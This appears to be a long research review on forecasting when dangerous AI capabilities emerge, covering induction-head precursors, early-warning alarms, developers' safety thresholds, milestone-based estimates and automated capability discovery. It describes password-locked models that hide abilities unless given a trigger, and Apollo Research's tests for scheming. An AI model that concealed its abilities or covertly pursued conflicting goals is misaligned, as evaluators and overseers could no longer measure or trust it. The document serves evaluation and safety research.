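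*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the current consensus as a middle view, in which reinforcement learning makes a base model more reliable where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its competence. Most of these results fit that view, but they come mainly from small open models and problems with checkable answers. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the strongest commercial models because the developers don't release the base versions. Work on agents is at an earlier stage. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that 84% of a trained agent's sequences of web searches never appeared in the base model's attempts at the same problems. But the base model gave those searches fairly high probabilities, which is more consistent with choosing better among existing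 strategies than with inventing new ones.

### Testing the base model first

If reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities reliable, developers can get a warning of what it will produce by testing the base model many times before post-training begins. This test should miss few abilities, but it would raise many false alarms. Before post-training, Zhang and colleagues' model solved 62% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose its developer had taken each of those successes as a warning that the trained model would solve that problem at least half the time. The trained model averaged 20% on single attempts, so it could have been that reliable on at most 40% of the problems, and at least a third of the warnings would have been false. Some of those warnings might come true later with better training methods, since Yue and colleagues found that six current methods all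 left a gap of more than 40 percentage points between the trained model's success rate in one attempt and the base model's in 256.

If reinforcement learning can create abilities, failing to find an ability when testing the base model is much less reassuring, and developers need to repeat the tests during post-training. On the middle view, they should focus on tasks where the base model can do most of the parts but never completes the whole.

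Neither answer applies to a model that learns from a stronger one. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on the written-out reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much more capable system, and it beat its base model however many attempts each was given. A developer who plans to train on another model's outputs should therefore test that model too.

### When elicitation fails

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it cannot supply the ability itself, for example by including a French–English dictionary. Nobody can try every reasonable prompt, so failed prompts cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting misses, but it does not show what the model could do with better tools, and it requires either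 good examples or occasional successes to reward.

In one of the password experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues trained some models to produce random tokens unless the prompt contained the password. Reinforcement learning could not recover the hidden ability, because the random tokens never included a good answer to reward. An evaluator who relied on this method to elicit abilities would have concluded that the models could not do the tasks, even though they could when given the password.

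## Signals inside a training run

Elicitation tests a model through what it writes. Developers can also examine the network itself, and saved checkpoints let them do this during training. If something inside the network changes before an ability appears, developers can measure that change and get a warning while the model still scores zero on every test of the ability. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly for one small ability, continuing a sequence of tokens that appeared earlier in the same text.

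### The induction head

A transformer processes text through a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines a type called the induction head. If token B came after token A earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, the head raises the predicted probability that B comes next. This works for any A and B, so it does not depend on memorised pairs. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models that had acquired induction heads became better at finishing the name "Dursley" after its first appearance. They became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

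An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the next position. Without that copy, the induction head couldn't find a position whose preceding token was A, because each position starts with information only about its own token. In the text "Mrs Dursley … Mrs", the previous-token head adds to the "Dursley" position the information that "Mrs" came before. When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head uses that information to locate "Dursley" and raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token.

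The circuit therefore needs two layers, and Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer models never formed induction heads. They then changed the design to let each head combine information about a token with information about the one before it, which made a separate previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models also became much better at using earlier text, and deeper models improved sooner. The original one-layer models had evidently lacked this particular mechanism rather than being too weak in general.

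In ordinary models with two or more layers, induction heads formed within a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The models also got better at using context in that window. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 before the window and about 0.4 afterwards, where it stayed for the rest of training. This means that the probability the models gave to the correct token was at most 16% higher at the 500th position than at the 50th before the window, and about 49% higher afterwards. Disabling the heads in the simplest models removed almost all of this advantage. For large models, the only evidence is that the two changes happened together, and for some of them this was observed across just 15 checkpoints.

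### Abrupt parts of a smooth curve

Induction heads produce a small bump in the pretraining loss when they form. Olsson and colleagues point out that many other abilities would be too small to show there. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the smooth loss curve is the sum of many abrupt improvements.

Baherwani and colleagues, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, built a task in which the separate improvements are visible. They trained a small transformer to produce 16 bits, each of which depended on 3 of 16 input bits. The loss stayed level for long periods between sharp drops, and each drop came when the network learned which inputs one of the outputs depended on. With a million such drops instead of sixteen, the loss would appear to decline smoothly.

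A single ability can arrive abruptly because its parts are useful only together. Suppose a network's output is the product of three adjustable numbers, a, b and c, and the correct output is 1. If the loss is ½(1 − abc)², training increases a at a rate proportional to (1 − abc)·bc. That rate is about 0.01 when all three numbers are 0.1, and about 0.22, more than 20 times as high, when all three reach 0.5. If b and c had been 1 from the start, a would have risen quickly at first and then levelled off, without a sudden jump.

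In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a model of this kind to guide an experiment on real networks. They trained two-layer transformers to match a handwritten character to one shown earlier and give its label. During training, they held chosen parts of the circuit in their finished state to see how the rest developed. Supplying a perfect previous-token attention pattern did not remove the jump. Supplying everything the first layer had to do shortened it from about 200,000 training steps to 75,000. The loss fell smoothly only when the network had nothing left to learn except copying the label to the output.

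They concluded that three parts interact: the previous-token head, the matching of the current token to an earlier one, and the copying. More kinds of character in the training data delayed the matching, and more labels delayed the copying. A developer who watches only the previous-token head could therefore misjudge when the ability will appear if a change in the data delays one of the other parts.

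*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports similar evidence from public language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Disabling one part of a circuit left a median of 17% of the ability. If each part had contributed on its own, between 50% and 83% should have remained.

Researchers already knew of hidden progress from grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. In grokking, a small network first learns its training examples, then suddenly gets new examples right long after its training loss has stopped falling. Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure that such a network had learned, and used it to define progress measures, which are internal quantities that improve while the test score is still flat. They could find the procedure only by studying a finished network.

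### The same ability at different times

Baherwani and colleagues examined when abilities appear in Pythia, a family of public language models with many saved checkpoints. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten seeds at each size. In one test, they gave the model a sequence of numbers, then the same sequence without its last number, and checked whether its top prediction was the missing number. Other tests included continuing a numbered list and identifying which of two people in a sentence was receiving something.

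The same ability appeared at very different points in training depending on the seed, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten models learned to repeat the sequence. Larger models acquired abilities more often and, on average, earlier. When an ability appeared, the model's probability for the correct token jumped between one checkpoint and the next, so the jump did not come from counting only exact answers.

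To find the cause of a jump, the researchers took the last checkpoint without the ability and the first one with it. They copied attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one without changing the earlier checkpoint's parameters. Copying the patterns of just 16 heads recovered most of the difference in performance, so the earlier checkpoint already had nearly everything else the ability required. This method can explain a jump but cannot forecast one, because it needs patterns from a checkpoint that already has the ability.

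Some attention patterns are much harder to learn than others. In another artificial task, the network had to attend to a few neighbouring cells in a row. It learned quickly with short rows, but with 512 cells it made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right cells, it learned almost immediately. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that induction heads also form later when the context is longer. Abilities that depend on picking a few tokens out of a long text should therefore tend to appear late in training, though a forecaster can use this only to predict the rough order in which abilities appear.

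The mix of training data can also determine whether a model gains an ability at all. Dong continued training a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on ordinary text mixed with passages of repeated tokens, which reward induction. When those passages made up at most 26% of the mix, induction appeared in none of 12 runs. At 28%, it appeared in 4 of 5. A developer who changed the mix slightly between generations could cross such a threshold without noticing.

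### The odds behind a single run

Ten seeds can show that outcomes vary, but it takes hundreds to show how they are distributed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the distribution of results had two peaks. Some runs had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, others had not, and few fell in between.

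As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Successful runs first appeared abruptly, well before most runs succeeded. When the researchers varied depth, the first successes came at three layers. When they replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure of error, the results still formed two peaks, one for failure and one for success, so coarse scoring cannot explain the peaks.

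Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a public family of language models, and reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values. They did this 80 times and trained each copy further on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, the copies with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One scored close to zero because its answers weren't in the required format, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters scored about 25% or higher. Much of the difference between the groups was in whether they used the answer format, rather than in the knowledge MMLU is meant to test.

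The distribution of training losses across such runs had a single smooth peak, with no sign of two kinds of model. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models with equal loss and the same training data have the same capabilities, at least for abilities that a model is only just large enough to learn.

Researchers usually train one model at each size, and they can learn little from a single run about how likely a model of that size is to acquire an ability. Suppose the chance is 10% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 90% for a large one. With one run at each size, there is a 40.5% chance that only the large model acquires the ability, and the same chance that only the medium and large models do. The ability would seem to require the large size in the first case and only the medium size in the second, although the odds are the same in both. There is also a 10% chance that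 a model fails where a smaller one succeeded.

If one training run fails to produce an ability, the success rate for that model size and recipe could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence. Even after ten failures in ten runs, the rate could be as high as 26%. An ability that looks new in the latest generation may therefore have been possible in the previous one with a different random seed. Repeating the earlier training run with new seeds would test this, much as Lenski's group reran evolution from frozen bacteria, but developers rarely repeat very large runs. Larger models did acquire the tested abilities more reliably, so luck may matter little for abilities that are easy to learn at a given size. It may matter much more for abilities a model can barely learn, which are the most likely to be new.

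### Forecasting from a precursor

Even when the timing of an ability can't be predicted at the start of training, it may become predictable once the ability's precursor has formed. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a preprint by Gunner Levi Howe, tests this with the previous-token head as the precursor and induction as the ability.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their seeds, on a small artificial language with recurring sequences. He counted the ability as present once repetition reduced a model's loss by at least 2 at two consecutive checks. A drop of 2 makes the correct token about seven times as probable. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when any first-layer head had a previous-token score of at least 0.10, which measures how much the head attends to the preceding token.

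The median lead time was 975 steps, or about 15% of the run up to that point. Runs with an early alarm also acquired the ability early, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 means the two orderings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated).

For comparison, Howe tried an alarm based on the training loss, with a threshold chosen in hindsight. Its rank correlation was also 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it went off after the ability had appeared. It ranked the runs well because it was detecting the jump as it happened. Howe had planned to compare the two alarms by rank correlation alone, and he reports that this was a mistake.

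*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested whether probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could warn while a model is writing that its response is about to fall into a repetitive loop. On a Mistral model, the probes detected 99% of the failures, but mostly after the loop had begun.

In Howe's models, copying improved slightly before the jump, but the timing of this improvement had a correlation of −0.03 with the timing of the jump. So, as the argument against prediction assumes, weak early scores did not predict when the score would rise, but a measurement inside the same network did.

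Howe then fixed the rule that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and published it before training new models. With a wider network and less repetition in the data, the forecast was right for all 10 runs. With a different artificial language, it was right for 9 of 10, which matches the 90% accuracy the interval was designed for.

A multiple of the alarm step predicts when the ability will arrive better than a fixed number of steps after the alarm does. When Howe halved the learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the parameters smaller, the gap between alarm and ability grew by a factor of 2.27. Across 80 runs with varied settings, the alarm went off a median of 84% of the way to the ability, so the ability arrived at about 1.19 times the alarm step. He published a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step and tested it at a learning rate he had not tried before,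 where it was right for all 5 runs. For an alarm at step 10,000, the range would put the ability between steps 11,100 and 13,600.

Dong found a similar ratio in public models. He fitted a ratio of 1.24 between the times of the two events in five Pythia models and used it to predict the timing in six others, with a median error of 5%. When he used randomly chosen heads instead of the previous-token head, the typical error was 42.5%. Dong presents this as a counterexample to Baherwani and colleagues' finding that abilities emerge at random times, but the two results are compatible. The seed can make the timing unpredictable at the start of training, and the timing can still become predictable once the precursor appears.

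### Runs in which the ability cannot form

Success on 30 runs that all acquire the ability is weak evidence that an alarm works. An alarm that always went off at step 5,000, whatever was happening in the network, would have given warning in all 30 of Howe's runs. Its leads would have ranged from 650 to 2,400 steps, and most would have been longer than the precursor's. To detect this flaw, researchers need runs in which the ability never appears.

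These runs are negative controls, which let researchers count false alarms without having to prove by testing that an ability is absent. Howe designed 15 further runs so that induction could not develop. Ten used the same language without repetition, so there was nothing to learn induction from, and five used a single layer, which cannot form the circuit. The precursor alarm never went off in these 15 runs, while the clock set to step 5,000 would have gone off in all of them.

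That result was partly luck, because in so simple a language only repetition rewarded attention to the previous token. Howe therefore designed a second language to provoke false alarms. In it, the previous token helped predict the next one, so training rewarded previous-token heads even without repetition. The precursor alarm went off in all ten runs where induction could not form, but a developer who had validated it only on the first language would have trusted it completely.

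Howe fixed the alarm by requiring two signals at the same check, the previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying. The improvement alone also gave false alarms in 2 of 10 runs. Together, the signals gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where induction did form, the alarms came in the same order as induction did, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The combination works because the head shows that one part of the circuit exists, and the improvement in copying suggests that the network is starting to use it for induction.

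The version of the alarm suited to each language did not go off in any of the 33 blocked runs in the language experiments. The false-alarm rate could still be almost 9%, and the blocked runs covered only the reasons for failure that Howe thought of.

Howe's earlier work on grokking shows that an alarm can easily look better than it is. In 466 training runs, one probe that required no knowledge of the network's mechanism seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. It then raised false alarms on new runs in which the network had learned the wrong structure. The probe had mostly been detecting changes Howe made to the training, which happened to coincide with the appearance of the ability. On another set of grokking runs, no method kept false alarms below 5%, because the blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before they succeeded.

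### Unknown mechanisms and larger models

The method's main limit is that someone must name the ability in advance and know how networks produce it. Researchers understood induction heads before anyone used them to make forecasts, and they had thousands of trained examples to study. Nobody has a comparable account of how a network finds a flaw in an unfamiliar program or plans a long deception. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) argues that monitoring how abilities form could let developers intervene before dangerous ones are complete, but notes that finding circuits remains labour-intensive. The probe that required no knowledge of how networks produce the ability failed, which suggests that finding circuits is hard to avoid.

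Researchers therefore have little warning before the first model acquires an ability. A precursor they find afterwards would help a second company whose model is about to acquire the same ability, or the first company if it starts again with a new design. It helps less with an ability that no model has yet shown, unless researchers can infer the parts that ability requires from a similar one.

There is also less evidence for larger models. Howe trained his models on one consumer graphics card. He checked the order of events in public models with up to about a billion parameters, and the previous-token head came before induction in all seven model series he examined, from three families. But the five Pythia series all acquired induction at around 2.1 billion tokens, and he had only one run of each, so he could not test whether the method distinguishes between seeds. Baherwani and colleagues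 stopped at 410 million parameters and Dong at 1.4 billion. Olsson and colleagues studied larger models, in which induction heads form in the first 1% or 2% of training. Every modern language model passes this stage early, so forecasting it would not help a developer anticipate what is new in the next generation.

Howe says he has not established that the method works on frontier models. He suggests that a large developer could calibrate an alarm on many small models, including blocked ones, and then apply it to the main run. If the 84% figure held at that scale, an ability that would appear on day 60 of training would set off the alarm around day 50. Nine or ten days is enough time to pause a run or restrict access to its checkpoints, but not to develop a new safeguard.

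An alarm calibrated on old models may also stop working when the training method changes. In one set of grokking experiments, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps with few false alarms. When Howe altered the training so that the overall size of the parameters no longer tracked progress, the forecaster stopped giving useful warnings, because it had relied on that size to avoid false alarms. A simpler probe still gave thousands of steps of warning but was easier to fool. Developers would therefore have to recalibrate their alarms for each new generation.

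## Testing the component skills of an ability

Setting alarms inside a neural network requires access to its checkpoints and knowledge of the circuit behind the ability. Evaluators who lack either can look for precursors in the model's behavior. They list the skills that the ability would require, test each one, and set an alarm level well below the full ability. For example, an alarm for breaking into computer networks might go off when a model can reliably do two of the component tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it, even though no model has broken into a network.

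The argument against prediction leaves out scores on component skills. How much these scores help with prediction depends on whether evaluators can list the right components and whether a model that has those components will soon have the full ability.

### Alarm levels in developers' policies

Google called its dangerous-capability tests an "early warning system" in *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models. Those models could solve entry-level hacking exercises but struggled with ones that needed longer exploration and planning. Most large developers now have a written policy that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and they compare evaluation results with those thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of 12 such policies.

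Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of capabilities with which a model could cause severe harm if Google took no precautions. It also sets a lower alert threshold, meant to warn Google that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google estimates how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards, but if Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may be just to move the alert threshold. Moving the threshold is an easy way to correct a false alarm, but a developer could also use it to dismiss a real one.

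The right gap between the alarm level and the dangerous level depends on how fast models are improving. Suppose the dangerous task would take an expert ten hours, and a developer tests its models every six months. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 8 months, an alarm at about six hours is early enough. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the alarm has to be at about four hours. Both doubling times are estimates for cyber tasks in the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the institute made them only three months apart. Google's framework lets the company test more often or adjust its thresholds when progress speeds up.

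Microsoft looks for "leading indicators" in general benchmarks instead of testing the components of a particular threat. Under its rules for choosing benchmarks, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the best models should typically score below 70%, to leave room for improvement, and the benchmark should measure an advanced capability such as mathematical reasoning, not an application such as predicting financial markets. This approach works only if dangerous abilities improve along with general ones.

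### New abilities as new combinations

Testing component skills makes the most sense if new abilities are mostly new combinations of old skills. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early proposal for dangerous-capability testing, predicted that the riskiest scenarios would combine several dangerous capabilities. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a mathematical reason why larger models should be able to combine more skills.

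"A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models" assumes that understanding a piece of text requires a few skills drawn at random from a long list. One of its examples is a sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Working out who "they" are takes some knowledge of demonstrations. A model that gives equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on a question that a person would answer with certainty. Scaling laws predict that the avoidable part of a model's loss roughly halves when parameters and training text both grow tenfold, so the larger model must make fewer such mistakes.

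By a rough calculation, a model that fails on 10% of the texts that need any one skill should fail on at most about 20% of the texts that need a given pair. Once its error rate halves, it handles pairs about as well as it used to handle single skills. Arora and Goyal prove a more careful version of this for random combinations. This implies that the number of skills a model can combine roughly doubles each time the model grows tenfold.

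If that is right, a model that can combine two skills is two tenfold increases away from combining eight, and a developer would have plenty of warning. But the theory covers only pretraining and the understanding of text, while a cyberattack also requires the model to act on its understanding over many steps. The theory also assumes that a lower loss leads to fewer mistakes on questions about the text.

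A model that combines many skills can't have seen all the combinations in training. A list of 1,000 skills contains about 8.25 trillion different sets of five. Ten trillion tokens of training text, at 20 tokens a sentence, make 500 billion sentences. Even if every sentence showed a different set of five, the text would cover only about 6% of the sets.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a test. The researchers collected 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. The evaluator picks k skills and a topic at random and asks the model for a text of at most k − 1 sentences that illustrates all the skills. This is hard for people too. The researchers needed more than seven minutes on average to write a text with four skills. The table gives the share of 100 combinations for which the best of a model's three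 attempts earned full marks, as graded by GPT-4.

| Skills to combine | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-2, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 53% | 28% |
| 3 | 68% | 20% | 2% |
| 4 | 52% | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 4% | not tested |
| 6 | 29% | not tested | not tested |

In a stricter version, Yu and colleagues removed the commonest skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text mentioned it by name. GPT-4's score fell to 12% with five skills and 8% with six. They estimated that a large public collection of training text could contain at most 7% of the possible combinations of five skills and a topic, and 0.1% of those with six. GPT-4 must therefore have produced some combinations that were not in that collection. However, OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data. If GPT-4 trained on twice as much text, the limit for five skills would rise to 14% and the 12% would prove nothing.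 The result for six skills is much stronger, because it would hold until the text was about 80 times as large. (Both limits assume that the skills occur independently of one another, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs.)

In the original version, GPT-4 correctly illustrated 96% of the skills when it had to combine two. If it had been as reliable with six, it would have got all six right about 78% of the time (0.96^6). It did so only 29% of the time, partly because its success rate on individual skills fell to 84%. GPT-4 became less reliable at each skill as it had to combine more of them, so an evaluator who had tested only pairs would have greatly overestimated its performance on larger sets.

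### Models that can do the parts but not the whole

Newer models also fail at combinations after succeeding at the parts. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, had a strong model break 354 mathematics problems into intermediate steps. They then gave six other models each step separately, the whole problem, the problem with a list of the steps, and the problem with the steps and their answers. On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model solved every step they tested at least once in eight attempts but never solved the whole problem, even when given the answers to the steps. After they removed problems with suspected grading errors, the range was 24% to 37%.

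Those percentages are not typical of mathematics problems, because Wang and colleagues chose problems on which one small model showed this gap. They also left out the last step of each problem, combining the intermediate results, because its answer is practically the answer to the whole problem. Some of the models may have been unable to do that step. An evaluator can make the same mistake with a dangerous ability by listing every obvious component but forgetting the skill of combining them.

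Planning can also be a missing component. On 38 AIME mathematics problems that it had previously failed, a small model solved 45% within eight attempts when given the right list of steps, but only 13% when given a list from a different problem.

In software, even the best models still complete individual steps far more often than whole tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) measures agents on 69 programming tasks in which each step builds on the agent's own earlier code. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the steps but got through every step of a task in only 18.5% of attempts, and 38 of the tasks were never completed by any model. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 45.8% of its attempts at tasks about making a program faster, but no model completed more than 8.8% of attempts at tasks about changing a program's behaviour from release to release. Forecasters therefore need to know how the steps depend on one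 another to convert the share of steps passed into a success rate for whole tasks.

The conversion is much easier when the steps are alike and don't depend on the model's earlier mistakes, though few of the abilities that worry developers are this uniform. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses a puzzle in which the player moves disks one at a time according to a fixed strategy. The researchers knew the correct input and output of each step, so they could estimate a model's success rate per step from a random sample. The error rate hardly changed as they added disks, so they could estimate beforehand how a very long run would go.

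### Apollo Research's back-test

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) is a rare check on whether early-warning tests were useful. Apollo tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with their developers' or users' goals. In May 2024 it built tests of two skills it thought scheming would require: reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what other people know. In December it published tests of scheming itself. It later ran every evaluation in both sets 100 times on each of 22 models. Each test had an easy, a medium and a hard version, which differed in how many hints the model got.

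The easy versions of the precursor tests predicted scheming scores somewhat, but the hard versions were useless or misleading. A precursor test can give warning only if there is a score below which no model does well at scheming. Apollo tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each level of difficulty, with one threshold for the precursor test and one for scheming. Some pairs produced few misses, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high that hardly any model reached it. Scores on the precursor tests also explained little of the variation in scheming scores. Apollo chose its thresholds in hindsight, whereas a developer in May 2024 would have had to choose them before the scheming tests existed.

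Apollo gives two explanations. The first is that the hard precursor tests usually depended on one unexpected insight that even very capable models missed, and many models scored zero as a result. These tests were harder in some ways than the scheming tests, even though a precursor is supposed to appear before the ability it warns of. The second is that the scheming tests partly measured what models tend to do, which tests of their skills can't measure.

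A comparison with general capability supports the second explanation. Scores on the precursor tests had a correlation of 0.816 with an index of general intelligence, so the index accounted for about two thirds of the variation between models. For scheming, the correlation was 0.412, which accounts for about a sixth of the variation, and it was not statistically significant. The precursor tests may therefore have mostly measured general capability, which a developer could have assessed with ordinary benchmarks.

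Apollo warns against drawing broad conclusions from one small set of tests, and says its analysis is less rigorous than a published paper. The analysis also compared models with one another instead of measuring how many months of warning the precursor tests would have given. Still, a specialist group had designed these precursor tests carefully and used them in practice, and their warnings were not reliable enough for high-stakes decisions.

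Apollo recommends testing the ability itself wherever possible, and building precursor tests only where it isn't. A model that passes a direct test already has the ability, but the test can give earlier warning if it also records how far a model gets before it fails.

### Partial progress on the whole task

The UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated network attack tests component skills directly. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the attack, but it completed an average of 16 steps, which showed that it could already do much of it. Claude Mythos Preview later finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

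No one could have predicted from the step count alone when a model would finish. Opus 4.6 came out about two months before Mythos Preview, so even someone who had treated 16 steps as a warning would have had little time to respond. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished as well, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute.

A model's apparent progress also depends on how the test's designers divide the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the same 32 steps into 9 milestones and measures progress by milestones, so a model that is halfway through the steps may not be halfway through the milestones.

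A fixed order of steps can hide skills too. The institute has a second simulated attack, called Cooling Tower, on a network that includes industrial control systems. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete it, but *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Its failure therefore said little about how well it could attack industrial systems. A later checkpoint of the model got through and completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. (Neither simulation had active defenders, and models paid no penalty for setting off security alerts, so finishing one doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-defended company.)

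### Estimating success from milestones

One way round an obstacle is to start the model on the far side of it. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues proposed dividing a task into milestones and testing each one separately, from a state in which the earlier milestones are already complete. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, give a simplified form of the resulting estimate:

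P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of completing the second milestone given that the first is complete. If a task has four milestones and a model completes each 30% of the time, it will complete the whole task 0.8% of the time, so 25 full attempts would probably all fail. But 25 attempts at each milestone would produce about seven or eight successes at each, which is enough to roughly estimate the success rate on the whole task.

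Højmark and colleagues compared such estimates with the actual success rates of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 on ten tasks, using 100 full attempts and 100 attempts at each milestone. When they counted a full attempt as successful only if the model had completed every milestone in order, the true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on one task. That rose to seven tasks when they counted any attempt that ended in the right answer, and the estimates were consistently too low. The models had found routes that the milestones did not cover, even though the researchers had picked tasks whose parts had to be done in sequence. Someone fixing a large program can often choose which bug to fix first, and an estimate based on one order leaves out successes reached in any other order.

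For tasks that a model could not complete even with milestones, Phuong and colleagues proposed that an expert choose among several possible next actions, ranked by how likely the model was to take them. Each time the expert chooses the action ranked i, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the model's most likely action and 1/6 for the next. On a task with ten successive choices, a model whose most likely action was right every time would get an estimate of 1 in 1,024, even though it might almost always succeed. Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimated success on all their tasks and that its estimates had little correlation with the true success rates.

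Milestone scores can also be too high, because when a person prepares the starting state for each milestone, it may be cleaner than the one the model would have left. The programming agents in *Multi-step SWE* had to build on their own earlier code. A milestone test that gave them a correct program at each step would have removed that difficulty.

The results are hardest to interpret when a model fails every attempt at every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates which success rates such a record rules out. If a model had about a 9% chance of success on each attempt and made ten attempts at each of four milestones, it would fail all 40 attempts 2.5% of the time. An evaluator who sees 40 failures therefore can't rule out a 9% success rate at 97.5% confidence. How dangerous a model with that success rate is depends on what it loses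 when it fails.

If the model has to start over after every failure, it needs four successes in a row, and it could make about 169 attempts at individual milestones before its chance of completing the task reached 1%. If it keeps all its progress after a failure, it passes 1% on its 11th attempt. The same 40 failures are therefore fairly reassuring if the model has to start over, but offer almost no reassurance if it keeps its progress. An attacker who breaks into one computer can often keep that access while trying the next, which is closer to the second case.

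The amount of testing required differs just as much. To give the same assurance when the model will make ten times as many attempts, an evaluator needs to see it fail about ten times as many tests if it keeps its progress, but fewer than twice as many if it always starts again. Both figures depend on the assumption that the model never does better in use than it did in tests from the prepared states. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the milestone tests cannot check this assumption.

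## Searching for behaviours nobody has named

Some newer evaluation methods don't require evaluators to list in advance the behaviours they are looking for. An AI model can invent the tests, or evaluators can search a new model's ordinary work for anything odd. Milestone tests, by contrast, work only if evaluators can list the parts of the ability they fear. The newer methods contradict the first premise of the argument against prediction, which is that any evaluation scores only behaviours that someone has specified.

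### Letting a model invent the tests

Perez and colleagues used language models to write test questions for other language models in 2022, but researchers still chose what the questions should be about. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, handed that choice to a model too. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", and the same model can play both parts. The search repeats four steps:

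1. The software shows the scientist a random selection of tasks from an archive, which at first holds only trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting.
2. The scientist proposes a new family of tasks and writes it as a Python program, with instructions, examples and a way to score the answers. It also tries the tasks on the subject and adjusts their difficulty.
3. The scientist compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
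4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. A program checks the answers if only one is correct, and otherwise a judge model grades them. The results go into the archive, as a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and as a failure if it consistently fails.

At the end, the software groups similar tasks, and the scientist writes a report on the most surprising results in each group.

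With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about 10 cents a task. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed well with human ones (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), though they were slightly too generous. Agreement was lower on the tasks that people found very difficult, where a new ability is most likely to appear.

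The choice of scientist affects which tasks are found. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented tasks for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups over the same number of rounds. Some were unlike anything GPT-4o had proposed, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest using several scientists.

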